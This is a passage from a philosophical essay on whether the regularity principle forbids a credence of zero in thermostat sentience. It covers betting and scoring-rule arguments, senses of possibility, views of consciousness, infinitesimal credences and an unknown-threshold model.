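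When two options have exactly equal expected values, Easwaran thinks a person may break the tie on other grounds, such as that one option might turn out better and can't turn out worse. Hájek agrees, using the example of a dart that lands at random on a point between 0 and 1. The probability that it lands exactly on ½ is zero, so a free ticket that pays a million dollars if it does has an expected value of zero. Hájek still thinks the ticket is better than nothing, and that the example counts against expected utility theory as people usually interpret it.

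A manufacturer with a credence of zero can therefore choose the second version of the software because it is never worse. But this works only if they still think thermostats might be sentient. If they have ruled that out, the two versions are equally good in every remaining case, and nothing breaks the tie. Easwaran can distinguish having zero credence in a possibility from ruling it out because he represents a person's state of mind by a set of open possibilities as well as by numbers, and an open possibility can have a credence of zero. Someone whose zero credence expresses complete certainty that thermostats aren't sentient can't use his reply.

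The tie also disappears as soon as the precaution costs anything. If the second version costs one cent more in total, its expected value is one cent lower, whatever it would do for sentient thermostats. The manufacturer would protect a million billion devices for free but would not pay a cent to protect them. Defenders of regularity can fairly call this jump arbitrary. Someone worried about swamping may like it, because thermostats then get consideration only when it is free, and their interests can never outweigh a human interest.

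Real precautions are also rarely guaranteed to be no worse. The example stipulates that the second version would be better for sentient thermostats. In practice, one permissive theory might imply that a thermostat dislikes being away from its target temperature, while another implies that it dislikes frequent switching. A version that helped on the first theory could do harm on the second, so neither version would dominate the other. A manufacturer with positive credences in both theories could weigh them. One with a credence of zero in each would have to ask how likely each theory would be if thermostats were sentient. Easwaran's approach allows this, since it permits conditional credences even when the condition has a credence of zero. This amounts to a second decision procedure, used only when the first ends in a tie.

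The tie-breaking reply stops the betting argument from proving that a credence of zero is irrational. Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* goes further, rejecting every defence of regularity it considers and arguing that the principle conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. The betting argument still shows a drawback, since a person with a credence of zero who wants to take free precautions can't rely on expected value alone.

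### The accuracy argument

Another argument for regularity leaves action aside and considers only how close a person's credences are to the truth. A scoring rule measures this by assigning a penalty to each credence, depending on whether the claim is true. Two rules are especially common. For a credence of x in a claim, they give these penalties:

Brier: (1 − x)² if the claim is true, x² if it is false

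Logarithmic: −log₂ x if the claim is true, −log₂(1 − x) if it is false

Both rules are proper, meaning that people minimise their expected penalty by reporting their actual credence. Not every rule is proper. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) describes a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the reported credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Someone with a credence of 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.48 if they report 0.6, but 0.47 if they report 0.65. Under this penalty, anyone with a credence below one half minimises their expected penalty by reporting zero.

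The two proper rules differ sharply about small credences in a claim that turns out to be true.

| Credence in thermostat sentience | Logarithmic penalty if thermostats are sentient | Brier penalty if thermostats are sentient |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 0.25 |
| One in a million | About 20 | 0.999998 |
| One in a trillion | About 40 | Just under 1 |
| Zero | Infinite | 1 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a credence of zero incurs an infinite penalty if thermostats are sentient. A credence of one in a trillion avoids that risk, and its penalty is less than two trillionths if thermostats feel nothing, so choosing zero seems reckless. Under the Brier rule, zero carries no such risk, because its penalty is hardly worse than that for one in a million even if thermostats are sentient.

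Even the logarithmic rule doesn't make a credence of zero look bad to the person who holds it. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, defines the expected score so that it leaves out zero-probability outcomes, which avoids multiplying infinity by zero. A person with a credence of zero in thermostat sentience therefore expects no penalty. No other credence can beat theirs in every case, because zero scores perfectly if thermostats are not sentient. A person could instead minimize their worst possible penalty, but that policy recommends a credence of one half in every claim, including thermostat sentience. To get regularity, they would need the more specific rule that one should never risk an infinite penalty, and that rule would apply only if the logarithmic score is the right one.

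McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* defends the logarithmic rule. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule whose penalty depends solely on the credence given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon thinks other rules penalise people for opinions that the outcome didn't test. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. McCutcheon finds this reasonable, because someone who made that mistake would in theory keep losing bets without limit, perhaps dismissing their growing debts as a hallucination. This defence is weaker for thermostat sentience, because no one could ever show the person that they had lost the bet.

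The Brier rule can also score a mistaken zero better than a nonzero forecast. *The problem with the Brier score* considers an event that happens about one time in ten. A forecaster who always says 25 per cent only overestimates the event's probability, but has an average Brier penalty of 0.1125. A forecaster who always gives it zero probability has a lower penalty, 0.1, despite repeatedly ruling out something that goes on to happen.

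Some people want to use the logarithmic rule without its infinite penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which assesses the confidence of AI agents, describes raising any reported probability below one in a million to that figure before scoring it. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, warns that capping the penalty can make the rule improper. Suppose the rule treats every probability below one in a thousand as one in a thousand when the event happens. Someone with a credence of one in ten thousand then scores the same in that case whether they report their credence or zero. If the event doesn't happen, they score slightly better by reporting zero, so the cap rewards them for doing so.

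Pruss shows that a proper rule with finite penalties, such as Brier's, remains proper if we raise its penalty for giving zero credence to a truth by any amount, even infinitely. He doesn't propose that people generally adopt such rules, but thinks someone sufficiently attached to regularity might have a reason to, because ordinary updating can never correct the error. An infinite penalty adopted for that reason rests on the worry about learning, so it doesn't add a separate argument from accuracy.

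Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions they expect to face. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule to those who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Someone who multiplies credences by a million billion devices should care a lot about that difference. But they choose the logarithmic rule because they already let tiny probabilities decide what to do. Someone who doesn't can use the Brier rule, under which reporting zero instead of one in a million raises the expected penalty by only a trillionth.

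## Is thermostat sentience possible in the sense that the principle needs?

The regularity principle rules out zero credence only for propositions that are possible. Someone who gives thermostat sentience zero credence can therefore accept the principle and reply that thermostat sentience is impossible. Whether that reply works depends on what "possible" means in the principle and on what sentience is.

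### Five senses of "possible"

Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap had logical possibility in mind. In the narrow sense, a claim is logically possible if the laws of classical logic do not rule it out. Those laws cover words such as "not", "and" and "all" but not words such as "bachelor", so "some bachelor is married" counts as possible. Tang objects that the principle would then forbid anyone to be certain that all bachelors are unmarried.

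A claim is possible a priori if reasoning alone, without observation, cannot show that it is false. This broader kind of logical possibility excludes married bachelors and false arithmetic. Its main fault is that it still makes the principle too strict about matters on which a person arguably can't be wrong. For example, someone experiencing blackness may reasonably be certain that they are, although reasoning alone could never show this.

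Metaphysical possibility, which Lewis used, concerns how things could have been. Many philosophers agree with Saul Kripke that water had to be H2O, because a liquid made of anything else would not have been water, however much it resembled it. Yet chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H2O. If regularity concerns metaphysical possibility, it lets a person be certain that water is H2O without any evidence. Tang expects most defenders of the principle to dislike this, since they want people to stay open-minded about anything that takes observation to discover. Lewis's framework, taken literally, has the odder consequence that someone who had never heard of hydrogen would be irrational not to be certain that water is H2O. The framework treats a claim as the set of possible worlds where it is true, so the claim that water is not H2O is the empty set, and the axioms of probability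 give the empty set zero.

Robert Stalnaker counts a claim as epistemically possible for a person if it is compatible with everything that person knows. With this definition, the principle lets people be certain of whatever they know, including Tang's claim about asteroids in 400 BCE, so it would permit much of the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

Hájek has formulated a doxastic version of the principle, without accepting it, on which a claim is possible if it is compatible with everything the person believes. Tang worries that nobody could break this version. Anyone who gives a claim a credence of 1 will normally believe it, so its denial will be incompatible with what they believe. By becoming certain that thermostats feel nothing, a person would make thermostat sentience "impossible" in the required sense, and the principle would no longer rule out giving it zero probability.

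Easwaran avoids some of this emptiness by counting as possible whatever the person is not certain is false. His version forbids giving zero credence to a possibility that the person still regards as open. Hájek describes this sort of regularity as a harmony between the possibilities an agent recognises and the probabilities the agent assigns, but a dogmatist can have that harmony too. To criticise someone who has ruled out thermostat sentience altogether, a defender of regularity needs a second principle, such as that a rational person keeps open whatever is possible a priori. Easwaran notes that many authors hold some bridging principle of this kind, and for thermostats the case against zero credence depends entirely on it.

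Tang's own version, which came up with the betting argument, adds a condition about the believer to a priori possibility. In symbols, for any claim p:

C(p) = 1 only if p is true in every a priori possibility in which C(p) = 1

The condition about the believer allows certainty about one's present experience. Tang considers a simpler rule, that people may be certain only of what they can know a priori, but under that rule they could not be certain that they are experiencing blackness, because they can't know this a priori. The condition makes no difference to thermostats, so thermostat sentience is possible in Tang's sense exactly when it is a priori possible.

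### Three views of mind

Sentience requires consciousness, so a thermostat that cannot be conscious cannot be sentient. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) classifies theories partly by what they imply about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experience.

Type-A materialism holds that zombies are not conceivable once we think the matter through. On this view, being conscious is just performing certain functions, such as gaining access to information, controlling behaviour and reporting inner states, and a physical duplicate of a person would perform them all. According to an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, thinkers such as Daniel Dennett and Marvin Minsky object even to asking how probable it is that insects are conscious, because the question treats consciousness as something more than the functions that brains perform.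 If the word "conscious" stands for functions that thermostats lack, "this thermostat is conscious" is false by definition, just as "this bachelor is married" is.

A type-A materialist doesn't have to exclude thermostats, since a definition of sentience could be undemanding enough to include them. Even a strict definition excludes only devices that fit a certain description, and we have to find out by observation whether an actual thermostat contains only a sensor and a switch. Regularity would still require a positive credence that thermostats contain hidden machinery complex enough for sentience. Doubt about the hardware is a strange reason to worry about thermostats, but this credence would count in the swamping sum like any other.

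Type-B materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. In the most common version of the view, consciousness is identical to some physical or functional property, as water is identical to H2O, and only empirical work can reveal which property it is. If thermostats lack that property, a device organised as they are could not have been conscious, though reasoning alone could not have shown this. If thermostats have the property, they are necessarily conscious.

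Chalmers thinks that physical facts do not entail facts about experience. He argues that zombies are conceivable, that what is conceivable in this way is possible, and that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something over and above the physical. A conscious thermostat is the reverse case, with experience added to a simple device instead of removed from a brain. If no physical description settles whether experience is present, a conscious thermostat is conceivable too, so it is possible by the same reasoning. It might still break the laws of nature, as Chalmers thinks zombies probably would, but that isn't enough to make it impossible under any of the versions of regularity.

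The table gives the verdicts, supposing in each column that the view at its head is true.

| Sense of "possible" | "Sentient" excludes thermostats by its meaning | Sentience is identical to a property that thermostats lack | Physical facts do not settle experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly logical | Zero forbidden | Zero forbidden | Zero forbidden |
| A priori | Zero allowed | Zero forbidden | Zero forbidden |
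| Metaphysical | Zero allowed | Zero allowed | Zero forbidden |
| Epistemic | Allowed if the person knows that thermostats feel nothing | The same | The same |
| Doxastic | Allowed if the person believes that thermostats feel nothing | The same | The same |
| Tang's version | Zero allowed | Zero forbidden | Zero forbidden |

The metaphysical version permits the type-B materialist to give thermostat sentience zero probability, but the permission is hard to use. To know that they have it, they would need to know which property consciousness is and that thermostats lack it. That knowledge would give them empirical grounds for ruling thermostats out, so they would hardly need the permission. Without that knowledge, a materialist who is certain that thermostats aren't sentient is like someone before modern chemistry who is certain that water is H2O and happens to be right.

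Chalmers also doubts that the comparison with water supports type-B materialism. He argues that someone with a complete physical description of the world could deduce that water is H2O, but not that consciousness is any particular physical property. He writes elsewhere that the type-B materialist therefore needs a much stronger kind of necessity than Kripke's examples supply. Even with water, someone who imagines that it is not H2O is imagining a possible world, one whose seas contain some other watery liquid. If that world had turned out to be the actual one, "water is not H2O" would have been true. Similarly, someone unsure whether thermostats are sentient is wondering which kind of world this is. Knowing that the answer is necessary, whatever it is, does not help them find it.

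### Zero on a priori grounds

The first column gives the best case for allowing zero probability. If the meaning of "sentient" excludes thermostats, only the narrowly logical version of the principle forbids giving zero probability to thermostat sentience, and that version also forbids certainty that all bachelors are unmarried.

But regularity only forbids giving zero to what is possible, so giving zero to something impossible can still be irrational. The entry *Logical Uncertainty* uses the example of whether the googolth digit of pi (digit number 10^100) is odd. The answer is mathematically fixed, yet a credence of 0.5 seems right for anyone who can't calculate it. Suppose the digit is even. Then "the digit is odd" is impossible a priori, and regularity permits a credence of zero in it, even for someone who simply guessed. That person would still be unreasonable, because they had no more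 reason to think the digit even than odd. Someone who is unsure whether "sentient" excludes thermostats, but gives thermostat sentience zero anyway, makes the same mistake, even if they turn out to be right about the word.

Someone who is unsure what "sentient" means can instead divide their credence among the rival analyses, as the mixture sum divides it among theories. Suppose they are 99.9 per cent sure that the word's meaning excludes thermostats, and would give thermostat sentience a one in ten thousand chance if it doesn't. Their credence in thermostat sentience is then 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. In the earlier example of a million billion devices, this credence gives the devices a combined expected weight of 10,000 humans.

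To give zero probability, they would have to be completely certain of the analysis, and the state of the debate gives them little support. According to Chalmers, the dispute between type-A materialists and their opponents usually comes down to intuitions about whether anything is left to explain after we have explained the functions. Most people think something is, and type-A materialists are a minority even among materialists. Chalmers is a party to this dispute, but a type-A materialist could accept his description of it. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) quotes an argument by David Christensen that even if he had never made a mistake balancing his chequebook, he could not be certain that he never would, so he should not be absolutely certain of any particular result. The same reasoning applies more strongly to analyses of "sentient", because philosophers have a worse record with those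 than careful people have with arithmetic.

A type-A materialist might answer that the doubt is only about a word. On one account, which draws on Stalnaker, ignorance of mathematics and logic is ignorance of what sentences mean. A person could then give zero credence to the proposition that thermostats are sentient, but some positive credence to the English sentence "Thermostats are sentient" being true. If consciousness consists only of functions, and the person knows every function a thermostat performs, then they have nothing left to learn about the thermostat's own condition. It would be odd for them to spend money protecting it because they were unsure what an English sentence means.

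Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the account doesn't explain how ordinary people can fail to know all of logic. Even if it did, it would help only people who were already sure of type-A materialism. Someone who gives some credence to Chalmers's view is unsure about more than what a word means, because on that view a thermostat's functions don't settle whether it feels anything.

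### What logical omniscience asks of real people

This positive credence may violate the axioms of probability, which, as philosophers usually apply them, require a credence of 1 in every logical truth and 0 in every logical falsehood. If a priori truths count as logical, and type-A materialism rules out thermostat sentience, then a credence of one in ten million in thermostat sentience violates the axioms. So does a credence of 0.5 about the digit of pi. People with such credences fall short of logical omniscience, the ideal of perfectly knowing logic and whatever follows from one's beliefs.

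Smithies (2015), in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, defends the ideal of logical omniscience. He thinks our everyday judgements of rationality support it, even though they seem to excuse logical ignorance. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* builds on work by Ian Hacking to develop a version of Bayesianism in which people can be ignorant of logical facts and update when they learn them. It still requires omniscience of ideal agents, who have unlimited memory and computing power. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring say that philosophers still lack a satisfying Bayesian theory that does without omniscience, and that some proposals merely replace it with another idealisation.

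Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that it helps to describe a logically ignorant person as giving credence to impossible situations. A chess player who fails to see that a move allows an easy checkmate has all the information they need but hasn't put it together. It is hard to say what impossible situation they could have had in mind in which the move was safe. The same may be true of someone who knows how a thermostat works and what "sentient" means but hasn't connected the two. If so, their credence of one in ten million reflects incomplete reasoning more than the probability of some way the world might be.

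None of this gives the person a reason to switch to zero. An ideal reasoner would know whether "sentient" excludes thermostats, and would have zero credence if it does and perhaps a positive credence if it doesn't. The real person doesn't know which of these the ideal reasoner would have, so they can't get closer to the ideal by copying it. Similarly, an omniscient reasoner would be certain of the googolth digit of pi, but that gives no one else a reason to pick a digit and be certain of it.

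Greco thinks that regularity itself suits only ideal reasoners. A person who gave positive credence to every coherent hypothesis would have to revise a vast number of credences whenever they learned anything. George Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculations of this kind are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. Real people first choose a simplified model of their situation and then reason within it. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and leaves out the chance that an opponent holds an "earl of quills". The probabilities of the possibilities in the model must add up to 1, so everything else gets zero. Greco thinks that adding a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", doesn't solve the problem, since even a familiar hand and a familiar bet can lead to an outcome that the model leaves out, such as an angry opponent with a gun.

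Greco takes open-mindedness to be a readiness to replace one's model. By this standard, a heating engineer who compares two thermostats on price and accuracy has done nothing wrong, although their model gives thermostat sentience zero probability. But this defence covers only possibilities that a person has left out of their model, and someone who asks whether thermostats are sentient has included that possibility. They could still give it zero probability, but they would need a reason other than keeping the model small.

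### If "conscious" has no precise extension

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about whether thermostats are conscious. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, argues that type-B materialism undermines this assumption for many animals. Type-B materialists think many of our ordinary beliefs about consciousness are mistaken, such as the belief that it is irreducible or unknowable from outside, so those beliefs can't determine which property the word "consciousness" refers to. We can't defer to experts either, because they refer us back to our own experience. The word can then only refer to whatever property is common to all and only the states that we recognise as conscious in ourselves.

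In humans, at least two properties fit the word "conscious". One is functional, perhaps entry into a "global workspace" that makes information available across the brain. The other is the neuronal mechanism that performs this function in us. The two always occur together in people, and Birch thinks that nothing in how we use the word favours either. An octopus might have the functional property without the human neuronal mechanism, and then there would be no fact about whether it is conscious. Dualists and panpsychists mostly avoid this problem because they think that a special property matches our ordinary beliefs about consciousness.

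Hartry Field gives a similar example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and their use of "heavier than" did not settle which they meant. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than an object on Earth, there is no fact about whether it is "heavier" in their sense. But if it has both more mass and more weight, it is definitely heavier.

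Thermostats resemble Field's clear case more than his unclear one. They have neither of Birch's candidates, the neurons or a global workspace, so they are definitely not conscious. They would be an unclear case only if some much simpler property were also a candidate, such as making a discrimination and using it to control behaviour. But people do this unconsciously too. Birch describes an experiment in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones even when the amounts appeared subliminally. A property that unconscious states also have cannot be the one that all and only conscious states share. This gives type-B materialists a good empirical reason to exclude thermostats, though not a priori certainty. A panpsychist could object that our "unconscious" processes have experiences of their own that we can't report.

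If thermostats were nevertheless an unclear case, the right credence in an unclear claim would matter a great deal. Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, set out the rival answers using the claim that Frida is tall, when Frida is a borderline case. Some philosophers recommend a middling credence. In the example of a million billion devices, a credence of one half in thermostat sentience would give the devices the expected weight of 50 billion humans. Field recommends a credence of zero in both the unclear claim and its denial, which is equally unclear, so the two credences no longer add up to 1. We can't simply use that zero in the swamping sum, because the sum assumes the ordinary probability axioms.

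Santorio and Williams show that it is surprisingly hard to avoid a zero here. They start from the principle that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinately true, meaning that there is a definite fact that makes it true. Let S be the claim that thermostats are sentient, and D the claim that S is determinately true. The argument then runs:

1. Given S, the credence in S is 1.
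2. By the principle about certainty, the credence in D given S is also 1.
3. If D is certain given S, then D is at least as probable as S, so C(D) ≥ C(S).
4. Someone certain that S is indeterminate has C(D) = 0, so C(S) = 0.

Santorio and Williams don't regard this as a good argument for zero probability. Some people think the future is open and that there is therefore no fact yet about whether they will catch this afternoon's train. They should be unsure about catching it, but this argument implies they should be certain they won't. So one of the premises must fail, at least in some cases. For thermostats, the most doubtful is the second step's assumption that a person could learn S and nothing more. If there is no fact about whether thermostats are sentient, it is hard to see how anyone could learn that they are.

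Defenders of regularity might reply that nobody should be certain that S is indeterminate. Santorio and Williams answer with an approximate version of the argument. If "nearly certain" means within one in a million of certainty, someone nearly certain that S is indeterminate should give S a credence of at most three in a million. That is close enough to zero for their purposes, but in the swamping sum it could still give the devices the weight of 300,000 humans.

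Birch considers several ways to treat animals whose consciousness is indeterminate, and they have very different results for thermostats. One is to treat such beings in every respect as if they were conscious wherever they might suffer. If thermostats were an unclear case that might include suffering, the million billion devices would then count as much as 100 billion humans, and no small probability would reduce that total. A second option gives absolute priority to beings that are definitely conscious, so thermostats could never outweigh people. A third gives definitely conscious beings only extra weight, so enough thermostats would still outweigh people.

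Birch is uneasy about both kinds of preference. He imagines a bird species that evolves human-level ethical thought and could use the same reasoning to rank humans below birds, because humans lack its kind of neurons. This objection is much weaker for thermostats, because a person who ranks them below humans can cite a large difference in what the two can do, whatever they are made of.

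## Do the known exceptions to regularity permit zero for thermostats?

Most versions of the regularity principle count thermostat sentience as possible unless the meaning of "sentient" excludes thermostats. Someone who still wants to give it zero probability can argue against the principle itself. Critics have described possibilities that seem to deserve zero probability, such as a dart landing on one exact point. These examples count against regularity as a universal rule, but they support giving zero to thermostat sentience only if it resembles them.

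### The dart and the endless run of heads

Suppose someone throws a dart at a square board, and its chance of landing in any region is proportional to the region's area. Easwaran asks how likely the centre of the dart is to land exactly on the vertical line that divides the board in half. The line lies inside a strip one hundredth as wide as the board, so the probability is below 1/100. The same reasoning with narrower strips shows that the probability is below 1/n for every whole number n. Among the real numbers, the ordinary numbers we write as decimals, only zero is that small without being negative. Yet the dart could land on the line, and it has to land on some vertical line.

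*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* points out that the example requires only that the dart have infinitely many equally probable positions, not that it be infinitely sharp. If each position had the same positive real probability, the probabilities of some finite number of them would add up to more than 1. Physical constants provide a less artificial example. Measurements leave a range of values open, and a scientist can divide that range into any finite number of roughly equally likely intervals, so any exact value must be less probable than 1/n for every n.

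The other standard example is a fair coin tossed once a second forever. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2^n. An endless run of heads can't be more probable than that, however large n is, so if its probability is a real number, it is zero.

Defenders of regularity often reply that these probabilities are infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. No real number is infinitesimal, but in the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that there are larger number systems, the hyperreals, that contain infinitesimals and obey the same rules of arithmetic as the reals. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using hyperreals to defend regularity.

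Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even an infinitesimal is too much for the endless run of heads. Suppose a second fair coin starts at the moment of the first coin's second toss, and let

A = every toss of the first coin lands heads

B = every toss of the first coin after its first toss lands heads

C = every toss of the second coin lands heads

The argument then runs:

1. A happens only if the first toss lands heads and B happens. The tosses are independent, so P(A) = ½ × P(B).
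2. A and C both consist of a fair coin landing heads on every toss, and only the starting times differ. So P(A) = P(C).
3. B and C are runs of heads on identical coins at exactly the same moments. So P(B) = P(C).
4. It follows that P(A) = P(B), and therefore, by step 1, that P(A) = ½ × P(A). Only zero is equal to half of itself.

The steps use nothing but elementary arithmetic, so they apply to hyperreal probabilities as well as real ones.

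Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects step 3. Two sequences of the first coin's tosses make B true, one with heads throughout and one with a tail followed by heads forever. Only the all-heads sequence makes A true. Howson concludes that B is twice as probable as A, although both probabilities are infinitesimal. A defender of Williamson can answer that Howson is counting sequences in a mathematical model, whereas the physical tosses in B and C match one for one.

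*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* avoids this dispute with an example about a round dartboard. One spoke runs from the centre to the edge, another lies one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on forever. No two spokes coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each spoke onto the next, which leaves the original pattern without its first spoke. A person who obeys regularity and assigns both patterns a probability must therefore think the dart is less likely to hit the rotated pattern, however little they know about the thrower. This is a serious drawback of the principle, since the patterns differ only by a rotation.

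### More possibilities than numbers

Hájek conjectured that regularity would fail for any fixed system of numbers once there were enough possibilities, and Pruss proved it. Suppose, for example, that the only numbers available as probabilities are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and that exactly one of four possibilities is true. If we add the probabilities of the four possibilities one at a time, the running total starts at 0 and ends at 1. If every possibility had a positive probability, the total would rise at each of the four steps, which would take five different numbers, but only four are available. At least one possibility must therefore have probability zero.

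Pruss's theorem extends this reasoning to infinite collections. Even with infinitesimals added, a large enough collection of rival possibilities will outnumber the available probability values. As examples, Pruss suggests claims about how many things exist, or how many universes exist that are unconnected in space or time, where the answer could be any of a vast range of infinite numbers. Hájek compares the dispute to an arms race in which defenders of regularity add numbers and critics add possibilities. Pruss's result implies that the critics can always add enough possibilities to outnumber the values.

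Hofweber, in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, accepts the theorem but denies that it refutes regularity. He regards numbers as measuring tools that we can choose after seeing what we have to measure. Whole numbers, for example, work for the sizes of finite collections, even though none of them gives the size of the collection of all whole numbers. For any set of possibilities, some hyperreal system is large enough to give every one of them a positive probability, while staying within an infinitesimal of any real-valued probabilities we started with.

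Hájek objects that this departs considerably from Andrei Kolmogorov's standard axioms, which fix in advance the numbers that can serve as probabilities. Hofweber replies that a small change to the axioms is enough if we require only that probabilities add up over finitely many possibilities. Hájek also suggests that the possibilities open to a thinker may be too numerous to form a set. Hofweber's result starts from a set, so it wouldn't cover that case.

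Even if the critics are right, the theorem implies only that some possibilities must get zero, not that thermostat sentience must be one of them. A person can give positive real credences to an infinite list of rival hypotheses by assigning ½ to the first, ¼ to the second, ⅛ to the third and so on. They could include a hypothesis on which thermostats are sentient in that list and assign zero only to claims about the number of universes.

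### Do people have infinitesimal credences?

Easwaran argues that people don't have infinitesimal credences, at least in ordinary claims. He assumes that a person's credences depend on physical facts about the person and perhaps their surroundings, and that real numbers are enough to describe those facts. If anyone has an infinitesimal credence, then some function must map those real numbers to an infinitesimal. Standard set theory can prove that such functions exist only by using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without saying how to construct them. Easwaran thinks the relation between physical states and beliefs can't be that elusive. Even the usual examples of functions that no computer can calculate can be proved to exist without the axiom.

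If Easwaran is right, no physical fact could make a person's credence one particular infinitesimal instead of another half its size. Someone could reply that physical quantities may also differ infinitesimally, or that credences don't depend on the physical world in this way. Easwaran grants that his assumptions are open to dispute but thinks it would be wrong to settle physics or the philosophy of mind by appealing to regularity. He also lets theorists use hyperreals as a convenient description, as long as they don't assume that every difference between the numbers corresponds to a difference in the mind.

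Easwaran's own approach gives the dart's exact landing point a credence of zero but still treats it as an open possibility. That approach may have drawbacks too. *Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) shows that real-valued credences are inconsistent with three further claims, taken together, about when a person is more confident of one thing than another. Versions of two of these claims have defenders, and Thong finds the third, about a lottery over the whole numbers, at least plausible.

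Easwaran's conclusion covers any claim we can state without mentioning hyperreals, including "this thermostat is sentient". It also applies to rational requirements, since he thinks rationality can't require a physical being to have a particular hyperreal credence. But if he is wrong and people can have infinitesimal credences, someone worried about swamping would have good reason to want one.

### What an infinitesimal credence would do

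Let ε be an infinitesimal credence in thermostat sentience. In the earlier example of a million billion devices, the expected weight is 10^11 × ε humans. For this to equal even one human, ε would have to be 10^-11, and every infinitesimal is smaller than that. The same is true for any finite number of devices, because multiplying an infinitesimal by an ordinary number always gives another infinitesimal. The credence is positive, as regularity demands, and swamping never occurs. (If there were infinitely many devices, the product could be infinitesimal, ordinary or infinite, depending on the numbers.)

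An infinitesimal credence also improves on zero when precautions are free. The expected benefit of a free precaution is then greater than zero, so the manufacturer has a reason to take it without needing a separate rule for breaking ties. They can also weigh theories that imply conflicting precautions. Suppose they think it three times as likely that thermostats dislike being away from their target temperature as that they dislike frequent switching. Their credences might be 3ε and ε, whose ratio is the ordinary number 3. They still wouldn't pay a cent to protect any finite number of thermostats.

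The drawback appears when the person tries to learn. Let S be the claim that thermostats are sentient, and suppose the person's credence in some piece of evidence E was q, an ordinary positive number, before they learned it. By conditionalisation, their new credence in S is

C(S given E) = C(S and E) / C(E) ≤ ε / q

Even if E was so surprising that q was one in a trillion, the new credence is at most a trillion times ε, which is still infinitesimal. Easwaran uses this result against those who adopt infinitesimals to avoid stubbornness. Only evidence that had an infinitesimal or zero credence could raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one. Observing a dart's exact position, if anyone could, would provide such evidence, but experiments on consciousness do not, because people give their possible results ordinary credences in advance.

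Evidence can raise an infinitesimal credence, unlike a credence of zero, but ordinary evidence will never raise it to one in a trillion or any other positive real number. Lindley wanted the green-cheese hypothesis to have enough probability for the astronauts' samples to matter, and an infinitesimal wouldn't be enough.

The dart case also gives a reason to use infinitesimals that doesn't apply to thermostats. The dart has infinitely many equally probable landing points, and their total probability is 1, so any positive real number is too large to be the probability of each point. Thermostat sentience doesn't have infinitely many equally probable alternatives. Even if there are infinitely many conceivable theories of consciousness, a person need not find them all equally plausible, and unequal credences such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on give each theory a positive real probability.

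The same difficulty appears in the mixture sum. Its illustrative figure of one in 20,000 was a product of positive real numbers, which is always a positive real number. To reach an infinitesimal total, a person would need an infinitesimal or zero factor in the term for every permissive theory. They would have to think, for example, that the probability of integrated information theory is below one in a trillion, below one in a trillion trillion, and so on without end. The objections to the theory are serious, but they don't justify a probability that low. The fact that an infinitesimal credence would prevent swamping is not evidence about thermostats.

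### An unknown threshold

Someone might still think that thermostat sentience is a dart case, because sentience may begin at some exact level of organisation, and any exact level has a probability of zero.

Suppose that organisation runs along a scale from 0 to 10, with thermostats at 0.5, and that anything at or above some unknown threshold is sentient. A person with no idea where the threshold lies might spread their credence evenly over the scale, as they might for where a dart lands. They would then give zero credence to the threshold being at exactly 0.5, or at any other exact point. But thermostats are sentient if the threshold lies anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which is a twentieth of the scale, so the person's credence in thermostat sentience is 0.05. That would give the million billion devices the expected weight of five billion humans.

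The 0.05 is only as well justified as the even spread it comes from. A spread that is even on one scale is uneven on another, and *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* notes that the principle of indifference doesn't determine which scale to use. A sceptic could reasonably think the threshold is more likely to be high. We can represent this by setting the probability that the threshold is at or below t to (t/10)^k. An even spread has k = 1, and larger values move the probability towards the top of the scale.

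| k | Chance that a thermostat (at 0.5) is sentient | Chance that a being at 5 is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 5 | About 3 in 10 million | About 0.03 |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | About 0.001 |

The thermostat's chance of sentience falls quickly but never reaches zero. Lowering it this way also lowers the chances of beings higher on the scale. With k = 10, a being halfway up has only about one chance in a thousand of being sentient, which would be hard to accept if insects or fish belonged there.

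A person can avoid that result by spreading their credence evenly from 1 to 10 and giving no probability to thresholds below 1. They then give exactly zero probability to thermostats being sentient, and about 0.44 to a being at 5. The zero comes from the assumption that nothing as simple as a thermostat could be sentient, not from the dart, and that assumption needs its own defence. Believing a biological theory of consciousness would be a reason to make it, but the person would have to be certain that the theory is true, or at least that every permissive theory is false.

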